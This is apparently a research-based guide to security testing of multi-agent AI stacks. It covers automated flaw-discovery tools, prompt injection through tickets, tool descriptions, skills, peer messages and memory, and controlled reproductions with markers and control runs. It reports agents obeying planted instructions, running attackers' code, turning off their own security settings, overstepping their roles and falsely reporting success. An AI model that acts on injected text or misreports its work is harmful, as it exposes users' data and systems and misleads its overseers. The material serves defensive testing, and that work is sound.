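A real stack can easily have more candidate paths than testers have time to test. They rank the paths by how easily an outsider can reach the source, how bad the consequence would be, how many steps the path has and what checks could block it. Access and consequence should come first, since they determine whether the path is worth an attacker's effort.

The ticket path ranks high on access because anyone can file a ticket. Another route through the same graph runs from the private repository to the public channel in only three edges, but planting something in the repository takes an employee's access. That route should rank lower unless the company accepts code from outsiders. An agent can be vulnerable even if the public can't talk to it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, an attacker could trigger 225 of 365 confirmed flaws by talking to the agent,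 while content that the agent's tools took in, such as a web page, triggered the other 140.

Consequence depends on what the sink does and whether anyone can undo it. The company can correct a mislabelled ticket in seconds, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. Attacks that exhaust an agent's resources can also be serious. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* examined 20 open-source agents and found 36 new flaws of this kind in 16 of them. A tester who marks only data and code as sinks would leave these flaws off the map.

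Each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail. If each of the three agents in the example passed on a planted request half the time, independently of the others, one ticket in eight would succeed. But someone who filed ten tickets would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. Earlier tests are also likely to have missed the long paths. Of the 365 flaws that Wu and colleagues confirmed, 302 needed more than one tool. The number of steps is therefore most useful for choosing between paths that are otherwise similar.

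Checks vary in strength. A rule that the harness enforces in software, such as a fixed list of addresses an agent may contact, can justify moving a path well down the list. A sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to refuse dangerous requests should move it very little. Pirch and colleagues note that such guidance works only through the model, so later text can override it. A human approval step falls somewhere in between, depending on what the person sees. For example, someone who approves a post after reading only its title has not checked the summary.

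### Automated discovery

Drawing the graph by hand is slow, and several research groups have automated parts of it. Most of them look for taint-style vulnerabilities, which *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) defines as those in which untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation. Taint analysis, which is older than language models, marks data from outside as tainted, follows it through the code and raises an alarm if it reaches a sensitive operation.

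#### Tracing data without running the agent

Static analysis examines code without running it. Ordinary static analysis tools trace calls between functions, but agent software also connects its parts in other ways. For example, a developer may give an agent a tool, or let it hand work to another agent, by adding a name to a list. Wang and colleagues programmed AgentFlow to recognise 143 such constructions in five popular frameworks (code libraries for building agents).

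AgentFlow turns them into a graph with separate edges for control, meaning what can set what in motion, and for data. If one agent writes to a shared store and another reads from it, the graph contains the route agent → store → agent, which is the shape of the task file in the example. AgentFlow then searches for combinations of a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* that meet three conditions:

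- data can flow from *p* to *a*, perhaps through other agents;
- control can pass from *a* to *c*;
- *a* can supply the arguments of *c*, meaning the details of the action, such as the recipient and text of an email.

All three conditions are needed. An agent that can start a fixed nightly backup meets the second condition but not the third, because nothing it reads can change what the backup does.

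AgentFlow flagged 238 of 5,399 GitHub projects (4.4%), with 4,357 findings in total. The most common consequence was sending something outside. The findings are candidate paths, not proven flaws. AgentFlow includes by design every route the code permits, since nobody can predict which one the model will take, and an outsider cannot always influence the prompt at the start of a route. It also needs source code written with one of the five frameworks, so it could not trace the path through the coding agent in the example if the company had bought that agent as a finished product. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) addresses another gap by applying source-to-sink analysis to skills, where the dangerous step may be partly in prose and partly in code.

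Static analysis can raise many false alarms and still miss most real flaws. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier static tool, LLMSmith, on 20 open-source agents. It found 10 real flaws, missed 25 and raised 332 false alarms. Some of the false alarms involved operations that no user could influence, or that the developers had already protected with strict input checks. Others arose because LLMSmith linked pieces of code by matching their names, which produced connections that did not exist. It missed 16 flaws because its list of dangerous operations was too short, and the other nine because the code chose which function to call only while running.

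#### Using the trace to guide live tests

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, a tool that uses static analysis only to decide where to look. It finds each sensitive operation in the code and traces back to the functions that lead to it. A language model then writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use those functions. AgentFuzz runs the agent on this request, measures how close the agent came to the operation, and revises the request. It reports a flaw only when a test value reaches the operation.

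On the same 20 agents, AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with no false alarms, and Liu and colleagues had received 23 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities by the time of publication. They counted only one miss, but they measured it against a list of 35 flaws drawn from what the two tools had found, which leaves out any flaw that both tools missed. A better measure is their spot check of 83 of the roughly 800 places in the code that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, which found one real flaw. At that rate, the 800 places would contain about ten flaws, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

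The flaw from the spot check is relevant to the ticket example. The agent stored the attacker's text during one exchange, and the text reached the dangerous operation only during a second. AgentFuzz missed this delayed effect because it evaluates each request by what happens when the agent runs it. It could also miss a request that waits in a task file until another agent picks it up.

#### Testing tools in pairs

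*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the tools that agents use. Agents choose tools largely by reading their descriptions, so an attacker can describe a hostile tool as a helpful companion to a popular one. The paper's scanner, Chord, creates a test tool of this kind for each real tool and gives both to an agent. It checks whether the agent calls the test tool just before or just after the real one, and then whether the test tool can collect the real tool's data or corrupt its input or results. Chord runs each check five times, each with a different task.

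Chord tried this on 66 tools from two frameworks. The agent called the test tool alongside 50 of them, and Chord could collect data from 48 and corrupt the work of 45. Li and colleagues checked the results by hand, found no false alarms and regard the totals as a lower bound. But a tool counted if the attack succeeded just once in five rounds, so the totals measure how many tools are exposed, not how often an attack would work. The researchers had collected 281 tools and tested only the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or elaborate preparation. The attack also assumes that someone has already installed the hostile tool, which is much less likely in a stack with six vetted tools than in one that draws freely on a public marketplace.

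Testing every pair of real tools in a stack is possible but laborious. An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered triples, and most of these combinations make no sense as a task.

#### Working back from the sink

Wu and colleagues' ChainFuzzer avoids most of those combinations by starting at the dangerous tools and working backwards. It links two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, or if one saves something to a file or database that the other can read. A language model then discards sequences that no sensible task would require. From 998 tools in 20 applications, this left 2,388 candidate chains, which ChainFuzzer then tested by running the agents.

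The researchers checked 200 of the chains by hand. Of the 740 edges in them, 714 (96%) were correct, but only 183 of the chains were correct throughout, because one wrong edge makes the whole chain wrong. A tester's own map will have the same problem, so it is worth confirming each edge of a high-ranking path before building a replica to test it. The check could not measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed. Its filter may have removed some, since an attacker can use a sequence of tools that no sensible task would require.

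ChainFuzzer looks for chains among the tools of one application at a time. The path from the ticket to the public channel runs through three agents, possibly from three suppliers, so testers would probably still have to link the chains from each agent by hand. They can use the automated results to fill in the edges within each agent, marking which a program inferred and which somebody has seen in a log.

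## How failures arise between cooperating tools

A map of the stack shows where outside content can travel, but not why a component would act on it. A component usually does so because it assumes something about what it receives, such as that a document is only information, or that another agent has already checked a request. Five such assumptions recur in research on agent stacks. A tester who knows which one failed can tell the owners which check was missing.

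### Content that turns into an instruction

When an agent uses one tool to fetch a document and another to send email, a sentence in the document can determine what the next tool call does, because both tools work through the same model. The agent's developers assume that the document will only inform the email. Pirch and colleagues explain that operating systems separate programs more strictly, so two programs in one script can't read each other's memory and have to exchange data through explicit channels, such as a file. None of the four agents they studied separated its tools in this way.

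How often an agent follows planted text depends heavily on the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports results on 200 tasks with instructions planted in material the agent would retrieve. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted instruction in 9.5% of the tasks, and ignored it and finished the user's work in 77%. In the other 13.5%, it neither followed the instruction nor finished the work. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 132 tasks, or 66%. Opus resisted in 119 of those 132, and followed the instruction in only six tasks where GPT-5.2 did not. The paper attributes the gap to how Opus represents injected content internally. This is possible, but the counts show only how the agents behaved.

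Where the text appears also matters. In the platform's finance tasks, planting text in the environment alone worked only 18% of the time. The paper attributes this to the text being in ordinary web pages, which agents are less inclined to treat as authoritative. If so, a tester who plants text only in web pages may underestimate the risk from the same text in a task file.

A more resistant model lowers the risk, but 19 successes in 200 is still a lot for an agent that reads hundreds of tickets a day. According to *DTap*, current training addresses whether a user's request is objectionable, but not whether a retrieved instruction is authentic and authorised. The harness, which is software outside the model, can make part of that decision. It can label each piece of text with the tool that returned it. Once outside text has entered the conversation, it can also require the user's confirmation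 before the agent sends anything out or runs code.

*ATrust* (2026) tests a more flexible defence, in which a trained component widens what an agent may trust as its task proceeds. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks succeeded 50.19% of the time without the defence. Two attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 8.26% and 12.11% of the time, and the more successful one made false claims of trustworthiness. This is a large improvement, but when a check relies on a model's judgement, an attacker can still sometimes mislead the model. A fixed rule avoids this weakness, but it interrupts more legitimate work.

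### Descriptions and results that the model takes as guidance

Whoever writes a tool's description or results can influence how the agent uses its other tools, as the hostile companion tools in the Chord experiments did. Yet developers tend to assume that this text is accurate documentation.

Skills are an extreme case because they consist largely of guidance. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text, so a reviewer who reads a skill and finds nothing wrong has not seen everything it might do. Pirch and colleagues say it is a common misconception that a skill sets out a fixed series of actions.

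*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the text of a skill. Across 11 agents, it verified 104 vulnerabilities in which that text reached a sensitive operation and caused observable harm.

| Type of vulnerability | Number |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 49 |
| File disclosure | 27 |
| File modification | 22 |
| Unwanted network requests | 5 |
| Code injection | 1 |

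The main tests used permissive settings with nobody present to approve actions, so a cautious user would face fewer of these flaws. Eight of the agents offer an approval step, which covered 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. It stopped 58, a little over half of the total, and left 31 exploitable. Approval worked when it covered the operation and actually checked it. Creating the attack cases cost $2.19 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the agents under test, so both developers and attackers can afford to look for these flaws.

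The missing check is on the operation itself. If a command needs approval, the harness should require it whether the user, a skill or a tool's description prompted the command. Pirch and colleagues also recommend making the list of registered tools unchangeable, so that a skill can't replace a trusted tool with another of the same name.

A tool that passes review at installation can still become malicious later. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) builds a benchmark around MCP servers that behave properly for a number of calls, sometimes chosen at random, before they become malicious. Such a server could keep the same description throughout, so the harness has to check the results of later calls as well.

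### Requests from another agent

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second usually treats the request as legitimate because it came from inside the system. It may then carry out a request that it would refuse if it came from outside.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrated this kind of failure on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Many systems built with such frameworks have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and chooses the next step based on their reports. In the experiments, a user made a harmless request, such as asking what was on a web page. The page contained text that imitated an error report. The agent that read the page passed the report on, the orchestrator treated it as a real problem to solve, and another agent tried to run the attacker's code. The researchers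 had modified this last agent to record a unique string instead of running the code.

The experiments used four models that are now long out of date, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ran each variant of the attack ten times. The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web attack, depending on the orchestrator. These averages don't match the paper's per-model rates, whose simple means run from about 49% to 77%. The individual rates range from 2% to 100%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

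When users directly asked systems using GPT-4o to run malicious code, the systems refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Under the web attack, systems using the same model tried to run it in 58% to 90% of trials. In one case, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, and the agent responsible for reading files wrote it instead. In several others, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added a warning, but the warning never reached the orchestrator. The coding agent reported success, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

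*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of trust between agents. Every model it tested ran a malicious payload when the request came from a peer agent, and the paper suggests that models apply different security policies to other agents than to people.

#### Altered messages

Triedman and colleagues assumed that the agents were honest and that their messages arrived intact. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could intercept the messages sent to one agent. The attacker used a separate model to read those messages and write new instructions for the victim, adjusting them after each exchange. The attacker wanted the whole system to either refuse its work or add a specified unwanted behaviour to its output.

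The researchers compared four ways of connecting GPT-4o agents in two frameworks. The attack's success rate ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% in the main experiments. Chains, in which each agent receives messages only from the one before it, were the most vulnerable overall. When agents could discuss the answer freely, some noticed and challenged the more obvious manipulations.

The researchers also attacked two existing systems for writing software. The attack succeeded at least 75% of the time against MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the chief technology officer and programmer. He et al. point out that ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which limits what a manipulated agent can pass on. This offers less protection in the coding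 phase, where an agent's legitimate output is code.

Encryption and signatures would prevent most tampering of this kind, but would not have helped against the web attack by Triedman and colleagues, because the genuine agents sent every message.

#### Newer models

The 2026 studies suggest that better models haven't removed the problem. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that injection through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent test system. Attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did more damage, because compromising one agent caused the whole system to fail.

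*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervisor with nine subagents, each responsible for one area, such as messages or payments. A malicious subagent tried to persuade the supervisor to involve it in tasks outside its area. For example, the payment agent might seek a part in sending a greeting. Attacks that relied only on the malicious subagent's own messages succeeded on 85% of these tasks when every role used GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% when every role used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the risk does not necessarily fall with more capable models.

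False evidence was usually much more effective than a bare claim. When a malicious subagent told a Gemini 3.6 Flash supervisor that its role had grown, it took part without authorisation 16% of the time. When it invented a record of past involvement, that rose to 99%, and the system still completed 94% of the users' tasks, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. These rates measure only unauthorised participation, so they are not comparable with those of Triedman and colleagues, who counted attempts to run harmful code.

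*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an orchestrator changes course when its subagents disagree. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three remained loyal to the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. In the OpenCode harness, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3. However, the study lists only 760 of its 27,826 valid runs as ones in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so the 72.0% describes a fairly uncommon situation. Kimi-K3 also had the lowest score for harm at the end of a task, despite its 92.0% rate.

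The same study found that identity labels affected which subagent the orchestrator relied on. When the researchers swapped the labels identifying subagents from the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of three defences. Signed labels would make a swap harder, but the orchestrator would still give weight to a name when it should assess the evidence.

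An agent that receives a delegated task needs a record of who first requested it. The harness can attach that record to the task, along with the source of any outside content, and check the requester's rights before a sensitive action. It can also enforce each agent's role. Zhang and colleagues found that instructions to the supervisor and limits on communication did not consistently reduce the risk, and they call for explicit mechanisms to enforce the boundaries of authority.

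### Memory and configuration that outlast a session

An agent starting a new session normally treats its stored notes and settings as its own, and it may have no record that a stranger's text led to one of them. Pirch and colleagues note that when an agent compacts memory that has grown too long, the shortened version can preserve malicious content and influence later behaviour. If compaction also removes the reference to the original ticket or web page, an investigator may not be able to tell where a false note came from.

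Their May 2026 study treats the problem as one that operating systems have faced for decades. It compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what users and programs can access. The harness should therefore enforce its rules even when an attacker is influencing the model. The researchers tested four open-source agents with 16 attacks, grouped by the protection that should have stopped them. OpenClaw is the general-purpose original, IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation, and Nanobot is a version with very little code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment.

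The researchers restored each machine to a clean snapshot before every test, so a false memory from one attack could not affect the next. They watched the operating system to see what each agent did, since an agent's own account may be wrong. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| Protection tested | What the attacks attempted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
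|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Run commands found in a file, or code fetched from outside | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation | Reach other users' data, another skill's files or the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | Reach the agent's code, instructions, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | Message other people or fetch any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
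| Logging | Erase or evade the record | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

An attack counted as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts, so the table shows whether each agent was susceptible but not how often the attack would work. The researchers mostly used the recommended default settings, and a careful administrator could choose safer ones.

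Two of the attacks targeted stored content directly. In one, a skill overwrote the agent's memory, which worked on all three agents the test applied to. In the other, a user asked the agent to change its own settings and switch off security measures. This worked on OpenClaw and IronClaw but failed on Nanobot and NemoClaw. NemoClaw's design prevents the agent from reconfiguring itself.

These results came from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from seven to six, and the attack on its settings still worked. On OpenClaw the number fell from 16 to five, and the attacks on memory and settings both failed. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this, but the OpenClaw results show a large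 effect. Five is probably an undercount, because the researchers did not tailor the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5. OpenClaw also still lacked protections of its own when GPT-5.5 refused attacks, so an owner who later switches to a cheaper model could bring the failures back.

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that one coding agent could alter settings that another trusted. According to *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025), this weakness remained after developers had stopped agents from changing their own settings. Zhang and colleagues found that a subagent's influence on the supervisor could persist through memory after the attack messages stopped.

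An agent stack should check changes to settings and memory when they are written. Agents should not be able to change their own or each other's settings, and skills should not have direct access to memory. When an agent proposes a new memory, the harness can save it with a record of its source and withhold it from sensitive tasks if it came from an outsider.

### A narrow task with broad credentials

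A company's support agent may need to look up only one invoice, but its database credential gives it access to every customer's account. Developers who set it up this way assume the agent will use only the access its task requires. Nothing enforces that limit, so anyone who can influence the task may be able to use the rest.

Pirch and colleagues did not study inherited authority separately, but four of their attacks are relevant to it. Two were attempts to extract secrets, one from the agent's environment and the other from a file in the user's home folder. Both worked on OpenClaw and failed on the other three agents. In the third attack, one user asked the agent for information that a different user had given it, and all four agents disclosed it. In the fourth, an attacker asked the agent to send an unsolicited message to a third person, and all four agents did.

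Three of the agents therefore protected the secrets but still used their access on an attacker's behalf. They were confused deputies, like Tymshare's compiler. Keeping keys out of the model's reach is worthwhile, since a stolen key works anywhere, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do with the access it already has.

The missing check is a limit on each task's authority. For the invoice, the harness could issue a temporary credential that opens only the account of the customer who asked. The database would then reject requests for any other account, even if the customer had misled the agent. Pirch and colleagues propose similar limits for skills, so that a weather skill cannot read private email and a spreadsheet skill does not get unrestricted access to the command line. They found only limited versions in the agents they studied, such as IronClaw, which has just four broad permissions.

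Finer permissions can lead to too many approval requests. If the agent asks for approval at every step, users may stop reading the requests or grant too much just to avoid more of them, as they do with phone apps. It is better to derive permissions from the task where possible and ask the user only about unusual actions.

### Are seams a separate problem?

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research, argue that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to classes of weakness long known from earlier computing systems. Much of the evidence supports this. One way to test the claim is to suppose that every component is secure on its own and ask which failures would remain.

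| Failure | Would it remain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One user obtains another's data from an agent | No | The agent should check each user's rights |
| A skill overwrites the agent's memory | No | The memory store should reject the write |
| An intruder alters a message between agents | No | The receiver should verify the message |
| A subagent gains a role outside its area | Perhaps | Software can enforce roles only if someone has defined them for the whole system |
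| One agent alters settings that another trusts | Perhaps | Each agent may protect only its own settings |
| An agent relays a false error report from a web page | Yes | The report is accurate as a copy of the page, but the next agent does not know where it came from |

The first three failures, and most of those in the operating-system comparison, are ordinary access-control or message-security errors. Calling them AI problems may delay the repair, because the owners might wait for a better model when they need a permission check.

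The last row depends on what counts as a secure model. Pirch and colleagues say that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, so one could blame the false error report on the model alone. A perfect model would prevent many of the failures, but not all. In the ticket example, a triage agent could openly and accurately pass on a customer's request for private settings. If the task file doesn't record who asked, even a perfect coding agent can't tell whether that person may see the settings. The missing information has to come from the connection between the two agents.

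An ordinary rule would prevent the harm, for example one that stops the messenger agent from posting private repository content, and such a rule is often the best repair. But somebody first has to discover that this content can reach the messenger agent. So seams are better understood as a distinct place to look for flaws than as a new kind of flaw.

The GPT-4o results show that testing components separately would miss some of these flaws, so a tester who suspects one has to demonstrate it on the connected stack.

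## Proving a flaw with a controlled reproduction

Testers turn a candidate path into a proven flaw with a controlled reproduction, a harmless and repeatable demonstration on a replica of the stack.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a tester reports that strangers can steal the software company's private settings by filing a ticket. The tester is making three claims, and each needs its own proof.

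| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| A path exists | Configuration, code or logs showing that content can cross every edge | Text from a public ticket turns up in a posted summary |
| Someone can exploit the path | A run on the connected stack in which a person with only an outsider's access causes the harmful action, and control runs in which it does not happen | A ticket from an ordinary account brings a value from the private repository into the public channel |
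| Exploitation causes the stated harm | Facts about the real system, such as what the data are and who could see them | The real repository holds working passwords, and customers can read the channel |

If the coding agent ignored every planted request, the path would exist but nobody could exploit it. If the agent obeyed but could only reveal settings that the company already publishes in its manual, the exploit would work but do no harm. A replica can't show whether an exploit would do harm, because its secrets are invented. The testers have to find out what the real repository contains, usually by asking its owners.

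### What unproved reports cost

A person who reports a flaw without this evidence leaves the work of confirming it to whoever receives the report. The curl project has documented how much work this can be. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations, and anyone can report a flaw in it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its security team of seven experienced maintainers was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025. He also wrote that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe a real security problem.

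Language models made this worse, because a well-written false report takes longer to dismiss than a clumsy one. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reports that the team received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. According to LWN, a Linux and free software news site, Stenberg had already tried other remedies. He asked people to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little.

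At the end of January, Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send in badly researched ones. Its disclosure policy still rules out rewards. The junk reports did disappear. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the team confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities after March, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. Stenberg mainly credits better tools for the change, rather than the end of the bounty. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that countless other projects saw the same change.

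Arga Reksapati, an Indonesian student, found three of the eight vulnerabilities fixed in curl's April 2026 release with the help of an ordinary chatbot. In Elektroniktidningen's *Arga hittar säkerhetshål med hjälp av AI*, he says he treats the chatbot's output as hypotheses and tries to reproduce each flaw himself before reporting it.

Better reports still take time to assess. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October it has asked people to file less serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

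People can still disagree about whether a proven flaw matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches free software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities along with material for reproducing them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested repair would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The scanner therefore found real defects in 41 of 45 cases but greatly overstated the security harm. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% it confirmed is not directly comparable with the earlier rate.

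The scanner had also contributed to one of the year's most useful reports. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher used it to find a serious memory error and sent the curl team a packaged environment for reproducing it. According to Stenberg, the team confirmed the flaw within hours. They rated its severity high rather than critical because a real attack would need several unlikely conditions and would probably just crash the program.

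Stenberg asks for a reproducer with every report, ideally a self-contained program that the team can run. If the reporter doesn't supply one, the maintainers have to write one themselves, because they need it to understand the flaw and test the fix.

Flaws in agents are harder to reproduce because agents' behaviour varies between runs. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on AI browsers from five companies. Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported to it. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026), the other companies responded to some reports by saying that they couldn't reproduce the flaw, had seen it before or didn't think it worth fixing. Some of those answers may have been fair, but a vendor will find it harder to say it can't reproduce a flaw if the report includes everything needed to run the attack again.

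### Building the replica and planting a marker

The testers start by copying the stack into an isolated environment. For the ticket example, the replica needs its own triage, coding and messenger agents, task file, private repository and public channel, connected like the originals. The agents' credentials should carry the same permissions as the real ones but work only on the replica's systems. If the replica's coding agent could read more than the real one, the test might show a leak that can't happen in production.

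The testers then fix and record the version of everything that could affect the result, including the model, the harness, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions. The model's name may not identify its version, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. If the provider offers dated versions, the testers should use one. Otherwise they should record when each run took place and repeat an early run at the end to see whether the behaviour has changed.

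All the customers, tickets and source code in the replica are invented, but they should be about as untidy as the real ones. An agent can find a private setting much more easily in an otherwise empty repository than among hundreds of files.

The testers next plant a marker, a harmless unique string that shows a boundary was crossed if it turns up on the other side. Here they put it in a settings file in the replica's private repository. The string should be long and random so that a model could not produce it by chance. It should also look like an ordinary setting, so that the agents don't treat it as part of a test, but it should not work as a password for anything.

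The marker needs to be absent from the ticket. Otherwise, finding it in the public channel would show only that the stack repeats what customers write. The ticket can ask for the setting by describing it, as a real outsider would have to.

Other harmful actions need a different kind of marker. If testers suspect a stranger can make an agent run code, a command that creates an empty file with a unique name is enough to prove it. If they suspect a stranger can make it send email, they can have it send a harmless message to a mailbox they control.

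### Running the demonstration

Before the first run, the testers write down what will count as success. For the ticket stack, success could mean that the complete marker appears in a message in the replica's public channel within an hour of the ticket's arrival. The time limit has to allow for jobs that wait in the task file.

A script can check this condition by searching the channel's stored messages. The agents' own accounts of the run don't count as evidence. The messenger agent might report that it posted a summary when the post failed, or the coding agent might say it refused the request after it had already copied the setting into its summary. A success condition based on the system's state gives the right answer in both cases.

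Under this condition, a run counts as a failure if the coding agent includes the marker in its summary but the messenger agent leaves it out, because no outsider could read the marker. The testers should still keep the result, since it shows that the attack crossed four of the five edges and would probably succeed if the company replaced the messenger agent with a less careful one.

The demonstration should be as small as possible. One ticket that moves one marker into the channel proves the flaw, and copying the rest of the repository would only create more to clean up. The ticket and set-up should also contain only what the attack needs, so that it's clear which conditions the attack depends on. If it works only when the repository contains a certain kind of file, for example, the owners need to know that before they decide how urgent the repair is.

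After each run, the testers restore the whole replica from a clean copy, including the agents' memory, the task file and the channel. They also plant a new marker each time, so they can easily recognise anything left over from an earlier run.

They then repeat the run to find out how often the exploit works. For every run, including the failures, they save the following:

- the text that each model received and produced;
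- each tool call, with its time and the credential it used;
- the contents of the task file and the channel before and after;
- the full configuration and the marker.

These records contain a working attack, so the testers should restrict access to them.

### Control runs

The planted request is the obvious explanation when the marker appears in the public channel, but the testers use control runs to rule out others. Each control run differs from the attack in one respect, and the marker should stay out of the channel in all of them.

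| Control run | What the testers change | What it means if the marker appears anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No planted content | The ticket describes the same bug without asking for any settings | The coding agent reveals settings without being asked |
| One seam closed | The testers replace the job in the task file with their own description of the bug | The request reaches the coding agent by another route |
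| No access to the marker | The coding agent can no longer read the file that contains the marker | There is another copy of the marker, or another agent can read the file |

The runs without planted content matter most. If the coding agent reveals settings just as often in these runs, the company has a leak, but outsiders don't control it and screening tickets would not help. If the marker appears in 10% of the ordinary runs and 60% of the attack runs, the agent leaks settings by itself, and the planted request makes it do so much more often.

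When testers close a seam, they should keep the agents' ordinary work running. If they delete the task file, the marker stays in the repository only because the coding agent has no work to do. The replacement job should therefore still describe the bug, and the testers should check that the coding agent repaired it and that the messenger agent posted a summary. If both happen and the leak stops, the seam is a promising place for a repair. The testers can then close the other seams in turn, for example by blocking private content from the messenger agent's posts, and compare the results.

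To check that the marker could not have moved another way, the testers also search the whole replica for it before the run, and should find exactly one copy. After the run, they trace it through the logs, from the coding agent's read of the settings file to the summary and then the post. If the messenger agent received the marker before the coding agent opened the file, the marker came from somewhere else, possibly a note a tester had pasted it into.

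Since one run without a leak proves little, the testers should repeat the controls as often as the attack.

Testers should also confirm that the test itself works, because a broken test can make a vulnerable agent look safe. Even widely used tests can have bugs. NIST reports that staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent several days improving AgentDojo, a public collection of tests for agent hijacking, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. The work included fixing bugs in AgentDojo's standard attack scenarios.

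### The ChatGPT Agent case

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives a fuller account. CAISI's team included specialists in conventional security and AI agents, and they also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws.

The team found two conventional software vulnerabilities. At first they thought these were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

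If the team had assessed the software vulnerabilities separately, it might reasonably have judged them harmless. A test of the model alone would also have missed them, because they were in the software around it. To show that a chain like this needs all of its parts, testers can run the complete attack and then repeat it with each part removed in turn, which takes four sets of runs for a three-part chain. The owner can also use the results to see which single repair would break the chain, although the other weaknesses still need attention in case somebody finds a new way to combine them.

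OpenAI reported that the full chain succeeded approximately 50% of the time and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI had worked with OpenAI to find security issues, but it gave neither figure and referred readers to the company's post for the details. This referral lends the figures some support, since CAISI could have objected to a wrong number, but it is not an independent check.

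OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the 50% success rate, since a high rate is embarrassing. But it didn't publish how it defined success or how many attempts there were, so the rate could come from five successes in ten attempts or 500 in 1,000.

The repair time is plausible, even though it makes OpenAI look good, because the company runs the product on its own servers and can change it without waiting for users to install anything. SecurityWeek describes a similar case in 2026, in which Zenity reported another flaw in OpenAI's agents on 4 June and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June. A quick repair may be incomplete, though, and neither OpenAI nor NIST mentions a retest of ChatGPT Agent.

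### When the replica differs from production

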